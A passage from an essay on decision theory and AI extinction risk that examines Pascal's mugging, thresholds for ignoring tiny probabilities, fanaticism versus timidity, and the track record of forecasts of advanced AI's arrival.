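A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the improbable outcome is a future containing septillions of people, rather than extinction. A high risk of extinction makes such a future even less likely, so on this view a high estimate of that risk strengthens the comparison with Pascal's wager. The commenter still thinks people should care a great deal about a 10% chance of extinction, and objects only to the claim that tiny changes in that chance outweigh everything else.

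A commenter on Wiblin's post quotes a *New Yorker* profile that attributes this kind of claim to Bostrom. According to the profile, if there is a 1% chance of trillions of digital minds, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of 1% would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives today. Another commenter replies that Yudkowsky has explicitly disavowed such arguments in his talks.

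One way to tell whether an argument depends on a vast future is to recalculate it for the eight billion people now alive.

| Who pays | Chance of making the difference | Expected lives saved, counting 10 quadrillion future people | Expected lives saved, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balfour's Pascal, buying a pint | 1 in a quadrillion | 10 | 0.000008 |
| One of the 1,000 forecasters | 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 800 |
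| All 1,000 forecasters | 1 in 10,000 | 1 trillion | 800,000 |

If we don't count future people, the pint is worth about four hours of one person's life, and £2 spent on bednets would do far more good, but the forecasters still save many lives in expectation. An argument that depends on counting future people could still be right, because they may well matter, but it is much more open to the charge of being a Pascal's mugging.

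### Could precaution cause a catastrophe too?

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a problem for precaution that resembles the problem of many gods. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Manson holds that a precautionary rule specifies a kind of damage, how much we must know about whether an activity causes it, and a remedy. His "catastrophe principle" requires a remedy whenever an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe. But the remedy could possibly cause one too, so the principle also requires us to avoid the remedy.

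It is easy to invent ways that trying to prevent an AI disaster could backfire. A ban might prevent the invention of a medicine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic, and a forecast that advanced AI is near might start a reckless race to build it. Someone who says only that AI could possibly destroy us has no good answer to these stories.

Someone who uses probabilities has an answer, because two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. Suppose the 1,000 forecasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in 12,000 chance of causing one. Hiring them then reduces the risk by 1 in 60,000 on net, which saves about 133,000 lives in expectation. If nobody can tell which chance is larger, there is no case for hiring them. Wiblin agrees that there are strong arguments for doubting that we can predict whether today's work will help or harm.

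Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* that opposite stories rarely cancel exactly. If 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, even the tiniest remaining difference between the stories' probabilities outweighs every other consideration. Balfour's Pascal tries to cancel the story about the diplomat with one in which the same shop's pale blue packaging might calm a future politician. The mugger replies that the two stories need not be equally plausible. With only eight billion lives at stake, a remaining difference of one in a quadrillion is worth the same four hours of life, so Pascal can ignore it and choose the shop he likes.

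Turner and Hartzell note that Manson's objection is aimed at the weakest possible standard of evidence. Raising the standard avoids the objection, but someone then has to decide how much evidence is enough, and too high a standard would make the rule useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for. Hiring researchers is also a much milder remedy than a worldwide ban, so it can reasonably require less evidence.

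### Pulling wild estimates towards a sober prior

Karnofsky objects that people should not take very rough estimates at face value. He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is the better choice, because three reviews are weak evidence. The website BeerAdvocate addressed this problem by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. Under that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

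GiveWell's essay applies the same idea to the mugging. Suppose experience tells you that the value of your possible actions is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. This is your prior, meaning what you believe before hearing the new claim. Someone then claims that an action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of *X* too. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the correct method is to average the prior and the claim, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

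adjusted value = (0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1)

A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. The mugger's offer therefore gets less attractive as he raises it.

In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates but denied that a normal distribution suits cases like the mugging. The choice of distribution matters because a normal distribution treats extremely valuable actions as practically impossible. Suppose instead that one project in 1,000 is worth 100,000 and the rest are worth nothing. An assessor praises 90% of the valuable projects and 10% of the worthless ones. A project the assessor praises then has about a 0.9% chance of being valuable, so its expected value is about 890. Karnofsky's formula would adjust a claimed value of 100,000 to 0.00001.

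Karnofsky's general advice is still sound, even though the formula does not show that every large claim is nearly worthless. The people who estimate how much AI forecasting would help often want to do it, so their estimates deserve a large discount. In the example of the 1,000 forecasters, the group costs $6 billion, and a 1 in 10,000 cut in extinction risk is worth $340 billion to Americans, at $10 million per life. The group would still be worth its cost to them if its chance of success were fifty times lower than assumed, but not if it were a thousand times lower.

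Karnofsky also complained that people who take expected values literally have no reason to pay for sceptical investigation of whatever action looks best, even though that action needs it most. He puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. Both points favour forecasting, provided the forecasters are free to conclude that the danger is small.

### When should the research stop?

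Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, asks how anyone who takes existential risks seriously can justify a limit to investigating them. If the possible harm is the end of everything valuable, studying the risk further always seems more important than stopping to make a decision. Each existential risk could then absorb all our money and time, like a black hole. Munthe thinks that people who campaign about such risks must explain where to stop, or else explain why they do not also attend mass, as Pascal's wager would recommend.

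The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to an earlier version of this challenge that religious threats have much weaker evidence, and that he and others want only a moderate amount of research. Munthe answers that any cut-off for weak evidence is arbitrary, and that nothing in the campaigners' reasoning justifies moderation. He then sketches two ways of his own to justify a limit on how much we should sacrifice for precaution. One relies on an ethical theory of risk. The other, which he finds slightly more promising, relies on practical reasons for applying such a theory differently.

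The value of forecasting also has a simpler limit, at least when a reliable defence is available. A forecast of whether the threat is real can at most save us an unnecessary defence, so it is never worth more than that defence costs. Take the earlier example of a 1% threat and a defence that costs 10, but raise the loss from 500 to 5 million. Without a forecast, we should now pay the 10 to prepare. With a perfect forecast, we would pay it only 1% of the time, for an average cost of 0.1. The forecast is therefore worth 9.9, and it would still be worth 9.9 if the loss were a trillion.

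This limit does not apply to research that might invent a defence where none exists. Such research can be worth far more, because its value depends on the size of the loss and the chance of success. Funding should still stop when another dollar would reduce the risk by too little to be worth spending. Knowing when to stop requires estimating how much the research helps, and a person who thinks 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake would never stop funding it.

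## May very small probabilities be ignored?

The simplest way to refuse Pascal's mugger is to treat his story as having no chance of being true. Philosophers call this probability discounting. A discounter picks a threshold and treats every probability below it as zero, whatever the stakes. Discounters who put the chance of dangerous AI below their threshold could therefore reject the argument's fifth premise, and with it the duty to forecast.

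### Three centuries of thresholds

The idea that very small probabilities may be ignored comes from a puzzle about gambling. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to a French colleague, Pierre Rémond de Montmort, to ask what certain games of chance were worth. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, later simplified one of them into what philosophers now call the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays you 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds half a coin to the expected value (1/2 × 1, 1/4 × 2, 1/8 × 4, and so on), and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Bernoulli and Cramer both thought that nobody of good sense would pay even 20 coins to play.

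*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp, contains two answers that philosophers still argue about. In one, from 1714, Bernoulli wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". In 1728 he tried to work out how small. Someone who won't pay 20 coins to play seems to regard winning more than 20 as impossible. The smallest such prize is 32 coins, and the chance of winning at least that much is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + ..., or 1/32. If that chance is ignored, the five smaller prizes make the game worth two and a half coins. Bernoulli admitted that he could not fix an exact limit, since there is no good reason to ignore a chance of 1 in 100 while counting one of 1 in 99.

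Cramer kept the small probabilities and limited the value of the prizes instead. He supposed that 2²⁴ coins, about 17 million, would give him as much pleasure as any larger sum, which makes the game worth 13 coins. He told Bernoulli that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would be enough, but would never find the point at which a probability becomes zero. Decision theorists now call this approach bounded utility.

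In a 1777 essay, the French naturalist Buffon put the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such a man does not worry about. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translate the essay into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*.

Two philosophers have recently revived the idea. One of them, Nicholas Smith, argues that people with limited time can't assign perfectly precise probabilities, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson (2022) replies in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that this argument can be repeated. If people may ignore chances below some small number, the same margin of error lets them ignore chances below twice that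 number, then three times, and eventually all chances. Smith prefers a threshold that varies with the decision. When a decision has finitely many possible outcomes, the threshold can be lower than the probability of the least likely one, so it need not exclude any of them. This approach solves the St Petersburg game but not the mugging, because the mugger's offer has only a few possible outcomes.

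Bradley Monton wants a threshold that would let us ignore Pascal's mugger too, and sets it at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* he warns that people who always maximize expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up "poor and on death's door". Expected value is usually defended on the grounds that gains and losses average out over many decisions. Monton replies that we live only once, so we don't make enough decisions for that to happen. Wilkinson thinks this reply works for selfish choices but not for moral ones, because countless people make moral choices and some of their long shots will succeed. His argument applies better to donors supporting many separate charities than to people working on AI, because humanity can go extinct only once.

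Regulators have a related rule that a risk is *de minimis* if it is small enough to leave out of a decision altogether, which is different from accepting a risk after weighing it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) report in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that some people have set the limit at 1 in 10,000 and that 1 in a million is a common example. The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks that the limit is vague, but that nobody seriously doubts that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible.

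The table applies these thresholds to three chances from earlier in the argument: the low estimate of the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2056 and causes a catastrophe, the chance that one forecaster's work averts it, and the chance that Bostrom's mugger will keep his promise.

| Threshold | Catastrophe (1 in 1,250) | One forecaster (1 in 10 million) | Mugger (1 in 10 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
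| 1 in 32 (Bernoulli) | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Count | Ignore | Ignore |
| 1 in a million | Count | Ignore | Ignore |
| 1 in a trillion (Peterson) | Count | Count | Ignore |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Count | Count | Ignore |

Only Bernoulli's threshold is high enough to dismiss the chance of the catastrophe itself. The other thresholds differ on whether to dismiss the chance that a single person's contribution makes a difference. A discounter who wants to dismiss that chance needs a threshold far above Monton's, which is so low that Balfour's Pascal could not use it to dismiss the story told by the stranger in the pub, even though the story had only a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being true.

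### What counts as one risk?

Any threshold also needs a rule for dividing up the possibilities. A 3% chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years is well above one in a million, but the chance that it begins in any particular hour is about 1 in 9 million. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million and considers each hour separately would therefore ignore the entire 3% risk.

The same thing can happen with benefits. Pruss (2022) describes a game that is clearly worth playing even though every possible result is very improbable. A machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and a billion, and pays you that many dollars. Each result has a chance of about one in a billion, so a person who ignores chances below one in a million would ignore every result. They might instead discard results only until the combined chance of the discarded ones reaches one in a million. Pruss points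 out that they would still need to know whether to start with the worst results or the best. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities has a serious drawback, partly because the verdict depends on how one divides them up.

A better version is tail discounting, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call it in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. It ranks the results from worst to best, sets aside a very small probability at each end, and takes the expected value of the rest. The results set aside are used only to break ties. In Pruss's game this removes about a thousand of the lowest prizes and a thousand of the highest, and leaves a gamble worth about half a billion dollars. Dividing the possibilities more finely makes no difference, because their order and total probability stay the same.

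Tail discounting still has a strange effect near the threshold. Suppose one project would create 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold, and another would create one such life with a probability just above it. The discounter must prefer the second, however small the difference in probability. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind leads either to verdicts almost as extreme as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

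Ignored risks can also add up over time. Suppose a seatbelt has a 1 in 5 million chance of saving your life on any one trip. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would never fasten it, but over 50,000 trips it would have about a 1% chance of saving their life. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses seatbelts to argue that people who ignore small chances should look at the overall risk. That is sensible, but they must then decide which risks to add together, and whether to include other people's.

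### The case against *de minimis*

Lundgren and Stefánsson's argument depends on whether very small probabilities may be ignored. They first show that the threshold for ignoring a risk must depend on how many people face it. A village of 100 people might reasonably ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for each person. But if the world had 10²⁰ inhabitants, even a 1 in a trillion chance for each would mean about 100 million deaths.

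Suppose a regulator may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death as long as it falls on no more than 1,000 people. A new chemical imposes this risk on everyone in 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each. If each town council applies the rule separately, every council may ignore the chemical, even though it is expected to kill about ten people across all the towns and is almost certain to kill at least one.

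The alternative is to judge the risk to everyone together. The regulator must then consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, along with the other chemicals that people will introduce later, which nobody can do. Requiring it would also defeat a main purpose of the rule. The legal scholar Matthew Adler suggested that this purpose might be to save people with limited time and information from analysing every remote danger.

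AI developers could make the same mistake. If each new model had a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe, a company that ignored chances below 1 in a million could release every model without considering the risk. After 10,000 releases, the total chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 200.

Other ways of deciding which risks to ignore also have problems. Some people would ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but natural risks can be serious, as radon is, and some man-made risks have no natural counterpart. Others would ignore a risk if scientists could never establish that it had done any harm, but serious harm can go undetected. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined three substances that each add half a percentage point to the chance of death, the first raising it from almost zero, the second from 1% and the third from 10%.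 Doctors could identify the victims of the first, but they couldn't distinguish the deaths caused by the third from random variation, although it kills just as many people.

Martin Smith (not the Smith of the margin-of-error argument) would ignore abnormal possibilities instead of improbable ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson also oppose this version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. On this view, a discounter can't dismiss AI catastrophe just by assigning it a low probability. They would have to show that it would be abnormal for a new and powerful technology to escape its makers' control.

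### Paying for nothing

Kosonen (2024) shows in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that discounters can also lose money predictably. They violate the Independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it when both depend on the same coin toss.

In an invented example, a person who ignores chances below one in a million is choosing between a 1 in 600,000 chance of $10 million and $5 for certain. The chance of $10 million is above their threshold and has an expected value of about $17, so they prefer it.

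Now suppose someone tosses a coin before choosing. If it lands heads, they can choose either option, and otherwise they get nothing. Before the toss, the chance of winning the $10 million is 1 in 1.2 million, because the coin must also land heads. They ignore a chance that small, so the long shot seems worthless, while the $5 seems worth $2.50. But they know they will choose the long shot if the coin lands heads, so they will pay up to $2.50 before the toss to remove that option. They could get the same result free by choosing the $5 after the toss.

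Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), describes this type of exploitation as a difficult challenge for discounters and examines several replies. One is that discounters could resolve in advance to take the $5 and keep to that plan. This works if they can trust themselves, but their choice after the toss then depends on a threshold they applied before it.

### The devil's tickets

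Beckstead and Thomas argue that any replacement for discounting will also have unwelcome consequences. They imagine that you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. You accept. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

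| Trades accepted | Happy years | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade gives you a ticket with ten times the payoff and 0.999 times the probability of receiving it, so each trade looks like an improvement. But after 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night, and it is hard to believe that the last ticket is better than the first.

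There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept that every trade is an improvement and that "better than" is transitive, meaning that a chain of improvements always ends with something better than it started with. The last ticket is then better than the first. This response is reckless, because it means giving up a sure good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one, and it is almost exactly what other philosophers call fanaticism. The second is to deny that every trade is an improvement. This is timid, because there is then a point at which no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third, the non-transitive response, is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas set this one aside, though they say their paradox could reasonably make someone more confident in it.

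People who ignore very small probabilities are timid, in the sense that they eventually refuse a trade that is no worse than the ones they have accepted. With a threshold of one in a million, you would accept 13,808 trades and refuse the next. By then you would already be almost certain to die, so the threshold would protect you only from the more extreme gambles.

Cramer's approach, which limits how much value an outcome can have, does better here. If 1,000 more years were the best that life could offer you, you would stop after three trades and keep a 99.7% chance of getting those years. A limit on value can also justify refusing Bostrom's mugger. The mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, and Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day. Pascal should therefore refuse if no amount of happiness is worth more to him than 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 27 trillion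 years.

A limit is much harder to accept for other people's lives. Francis's *Summary* of the paper replaces years of life with lives saved, so each ticket saves ten times as many people as the one before. At some point a timid person must say that saving ten times as many people with almost the same probability is not better.

The limit also makes decisions depend on unrelated events. Suppose a timid person would rather have a 10.001% chance of saving 1,000 people than a 10% chance of saving any larger number. Now suppose that, whatever we do, someone in a distant galaxy will save 1,000 people there in exactly the 10% of cases where the larger rescue would succeed. Our choice is then between adding a 0.001% chance of saving 1,000 people here and adding a 10% chance of saving as many as we like. The second is obviously better. But when the distant rescue is counted, the first option gives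 a 10.001% chance that 1,000 people are saved, and the second gives a 10% chance that more are. The timid person must therefore choose the first because of a rescue they cannot affect.

An upper limit on value can even make a long shot the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was equally good. Its citizens can choose an action that gives everyone alive a modest benefit if the historians are right, or one that gives a few people a similar benefit if the past was in fact terrible. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the upper limit, and helping everyone adds almost nothing. The citizens might therefore do better to choose the second action, even though it will almost certainly help no one.

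### A defence of fanaticism

Since timidity has these drawbacks, Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. He describes a donor who can save one life for certain by spending $2,000 on bednets. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. This research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson concedes that he intuitively favours the bednets, even though the research has the higher expected value if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

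He doesn't trust that intuition, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust our sense that 1% is negligible, but they don't show that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance should govern how we spend our money.

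Wilkinson's strongest argument involves the ancient Indus Valley, whose history is still largely unknown. Suppose you reject fanaticism and do not prefer some long shot to a safe option. The value of the whole world also depends on how well people lived in the Indus Valley, which you can't change. If your uncertainty about that is wide enough, the long shot makes the world at least as likely as the safe option does to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. It is hard to deny that you should then prefer the long shot. But if archaeologists told you exactly how good life there had been, you would go back to not preferring it, whatever they said. So you should supposedly prefer the long shot now, even though you know you would not prefer it after years of research.

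In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that fanatics have the same problem. Wilkinson's argument assumes that if one option would look no better than another, whatever you learned, then it is no better now. A fanatic must think that some games of the St Petersburg kind are better than any prize they could pay. Suppose there are two such games, played with separate coins, and the second is clearly better because its prizes are slightly larger. Once you learn what the second game has paid, you would rather have a ticket for the first, since any actual prize is worth less than the game. So the second game is better now even though it would look no better whatever prize you learned it had paid, which contradicts Wilkinson's assumption.

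Russell finds a similar conflict in the argument about distant galaxies. It relies on the idea that events elsewhere should not affect which local option is better. Let W be a lottery that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same chances but create one life fewer each time, so W is better than either. Running W both here and in a distant galaxy should then be better than running X here and Y there. But we can link the lotteries by tossing an extra coin:

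| Extra coin | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2W − 1 | 2W |
| Tails | 2W − 1 | 1 | 2W |

X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so they can't be worse. If only the number of lives matters, the idea about distant events is therefore false as a general principle. One can restrict it to lotteries with finitely many outcomes and still use it to support fanaticism, but Russell doubts there is a good reason to accept the restricted version but not the full one. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

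Fanaticism has further drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and could build a utopia, but who spend nearly everything looking for an infinite payoff that they are almost sure is impossible. But Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that no one can fully satisfy anti-fanatical intuitions without giving up one of three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse.

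Suppose you are 99% confident that value has an upper limit and 1% confident that it has none, and you take a weighted average of the two views. The average also has no upper limit, so you will act like a fanatic whenever the stakes are large enough. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason to handle uncertainty about values in some other way.

The argument for forecasting does not require fanaticism. In the earlier example, 1,000 forecasters had a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the eight billion people now alive, and a person can act on that chance while refusing the devil's later trades. Anyone who relies on 10⁴⁵ future lives to justify acting on a one-in-a-quadrillion chance needs to defend a view much closer to fanaticism.

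### A tool that breaks

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would rather not choose among the three. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he compares decision theory to physics, where quantum mechanics and general relativity both work extremely well but no one has reconciled them. People made rational choices long before anyone wrote formulas for them. He thinks we can use the formulas where they help and disregard them below some vague level of probability, which he refuses to specify exactly.

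Richard Chappell objected in the comments that this doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone with a settled disposition about what to do at each of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they have a formula. Schwitzgebel answered that he need not settle in advance how he would respond, because the devil's appearance would upset so many of his beliefs that he can't say now what would be reasonable.

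Chappell is right that someone who faces the offers must do something. But Schwitzgebel's position is easier to hold for someone who only has to decide about AI research, because they don't have to answer the devil's offers. They still need some reason to think their decision is an ordinary one. A 3% chance of disaster and a budget of $20 million a year are both ordinary. One researcher's chance of making the difference may not be, and they can't tell whether it is because the boundary is vague.

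### Does the rule excuse refusing to look?

Suppose someone still ignores chances below a threshold *t*, and gives AI catastrophe a probability *p* that is lower than *t*. They will not pay for a defence, but they may have reason to pay for a forecast, because evidence could raise the probability above *t*, and the chance of that may not be negligible.

A person who updates consistently can't expect evidence to move their probability in a particular direction. If they average the probabilities they might end up with, weighting each by how likely they are to reach it, the result must be *p*. Let *a* be the chance that the evidence raises their probability to *t* or more. Those cases contribute at least *a* × *t* to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. Therefore:

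*a* × *t* ≤ *p*, so *a* ≤ *p* ÷ *t*

This ceiling is higher than *t* whenever *p* is higher than *t*². For example, if the threshold is 1 in a million and the threat's probability is 1 in 10 million, the chance that evidence will make the threat too probable to ignore could be as high as 10%, which is 100,000 times the threshold.

The actual chance of crossing the threshold depends on how reliable the evidence is. If a forecaster catches 90% of real threats and raises false alarms 10% of the time, an alarm would raise the probability only to about 1 in 1.1 million, which is still below the threshold. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, an alarm would raise it to about 1 in 111,000, nine times the threshold, and the chance of an alarm would be about 1%.

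| Threshold *t* | Probability now, *p* | Ceiling, *p* ÷ *t* | Above *t*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 3% (middle estimate for AI) | 96% | Yes |
| 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,250 (low estimate for AI) | 1 in 39 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | Yes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | Yes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 quadrillion (mugger) | 1 in 10 billion | No |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion (mugger) | 1 in 5 | Yes |

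The mugger appears twice because a very low threshold gives little protection against him. If Pascal uses Monton's threshold, the mugger only has to make his story five times as probable before Pascal must take it seriously. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal can refuse to listen to him at all.

A strict discounter can reply that a forecast prevents harm only if the threat is real, and the chance of that, *p*, is below the threshold. The benefit therefore counts for nothing today, even if there is a 1% chance that the discounter will want to act on the forecast next week. This reply is consistent with the discounter's rule, but it repeats the mistake in the coin-toss case, where the discounter would pay before the toss to remove an option they knew they would want afterwards. Russell notes that discounting allows information to have negative value even in simple cases. Here, the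 forecast would have no value even if it were free and accurate enough to change the discounter's mind.

The strict answer also fits badly with the practical reason for having a threshold. If the point is to avoid wasting effort on possibilities that will never matter, a 1% chance of needing to prepare for an extinction is worth some effort. A discounter who accepts this can still decline a forecast that costs too much or is too inaccurate to change their mind. But to dismiss every possible forecast without weighing its cost or accuracy, a discounter with a threshold of one in a million would have to put the chance of AI catastrophe below one in a trillion, and the low estimate for 2056 is 800 million times that.

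In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that someone who ignores tiny probabilities should still give the far future great weight. Her thesis distinguishes the chance of an existential catastrophe from the chance that one person makes a difference to it, and considers whether people should apply the threshold for ignoring probabilities to what they can do together. If they should, the 1,000 forecasters can count their joint chance of making a difference, even with a threshold of one in a million.

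## Can the arrival of advanced AI be forecast well enough?

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the argument fails if people cannot forecast advanced AI at all. It also fails if their forecasts are too poor to improve any decision. The hypothetical forecaster in the worked examples catches 90% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. No AI forecaster has shown a record that good, and several critics doubt that anyone could.

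### Seventy years of predictions

People have been publishing dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced 95 of these predictions to a single year each and compared them. The dates often differed by fifty years. Just over a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They also tested a popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

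Earlier research on expert judgement gave reason to expect poor forecasts of AI's arrival. It had found that experts do well when a task repeats, breaks into parts and gives quick feedback, and badly when the event is unique and the answer comes late or never. Someone who predicts that advanced AI will arrive in 2045 will learn very little about their own accuracy before then.

The best-known finding in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert. As a result, I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong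 sorted the predictions by occupation, 54% of those from researchers working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data were very sparse, but the groups did differ, and the people trying to build AGI were the most optimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* is less critical than the 2012 paper, concluding that such predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

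A sensible forecaster could keep saying for a long time that human-level AI is twenty years away. If it had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, then for as long as it hadn't arrived, the chance of it arriving within the next 20 years would stay at 50%. Each year without it is some evidence that the annual chance is lower, though. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace that allows for this, the chance of success within the next *n* years, after *N* years without success, is *n* ÷ (*N* + *n* + 1). AI research has gone about 70 years without producing human-level AI, so the chance for the next 30 years would be 30 ÷ 101, or about 30%.

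Laplace's rule gives the first year of research an even chance of success, which is far too generous. Starting from 1 in 100 instead lowers the answer to about 15%. Sarma and colleagues describe a more careful version by Tom Davidson, whose central dates range from the 2030s to the middle of this century, depending partly on how he accounts for the growth of computing in AI research. So even someone who knew only how long people had been trying to build advanced AI could not dismiss the chance of its arriving in the next 30 years.

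Armstrong and Sotala recommend being much less certain about any predicted date. Being less certain means taking both earlier and later dates more seriously, so this advice is not a reason to relax, though it is often taken as one. For example, someone who is sure that AI will arrive between 2070 and 2090 gives no chance to 2050. If they begin to doubt their judgement, they have to move some probability to years before 2070 as well as years after 2090.

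### How recent forecasts have scored

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports the scores. On four measures of AI progress, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

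| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Observed score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Observed score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake.

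The same people overestimated progress in other technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

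The organisers had also hoped to learn whose extinction estimates to trust. They found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views of the risk by 2100, so the accuracy scores do not help anyone choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

Crowd forecasts on Metaculus of when AGI will arrive moved much earlier between 2021 and 2023. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the forecast date as 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that it was still about 2033 in early 2026. Grace and colleagues report 2039 for 2023, perhaps because Metaculus has more than one question about AGI. Two large moves towards earlier dates suggest, but do not prove, that the crowd had been reacting too slowly, because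 a consistent forecaster's revisions should not be predictable.

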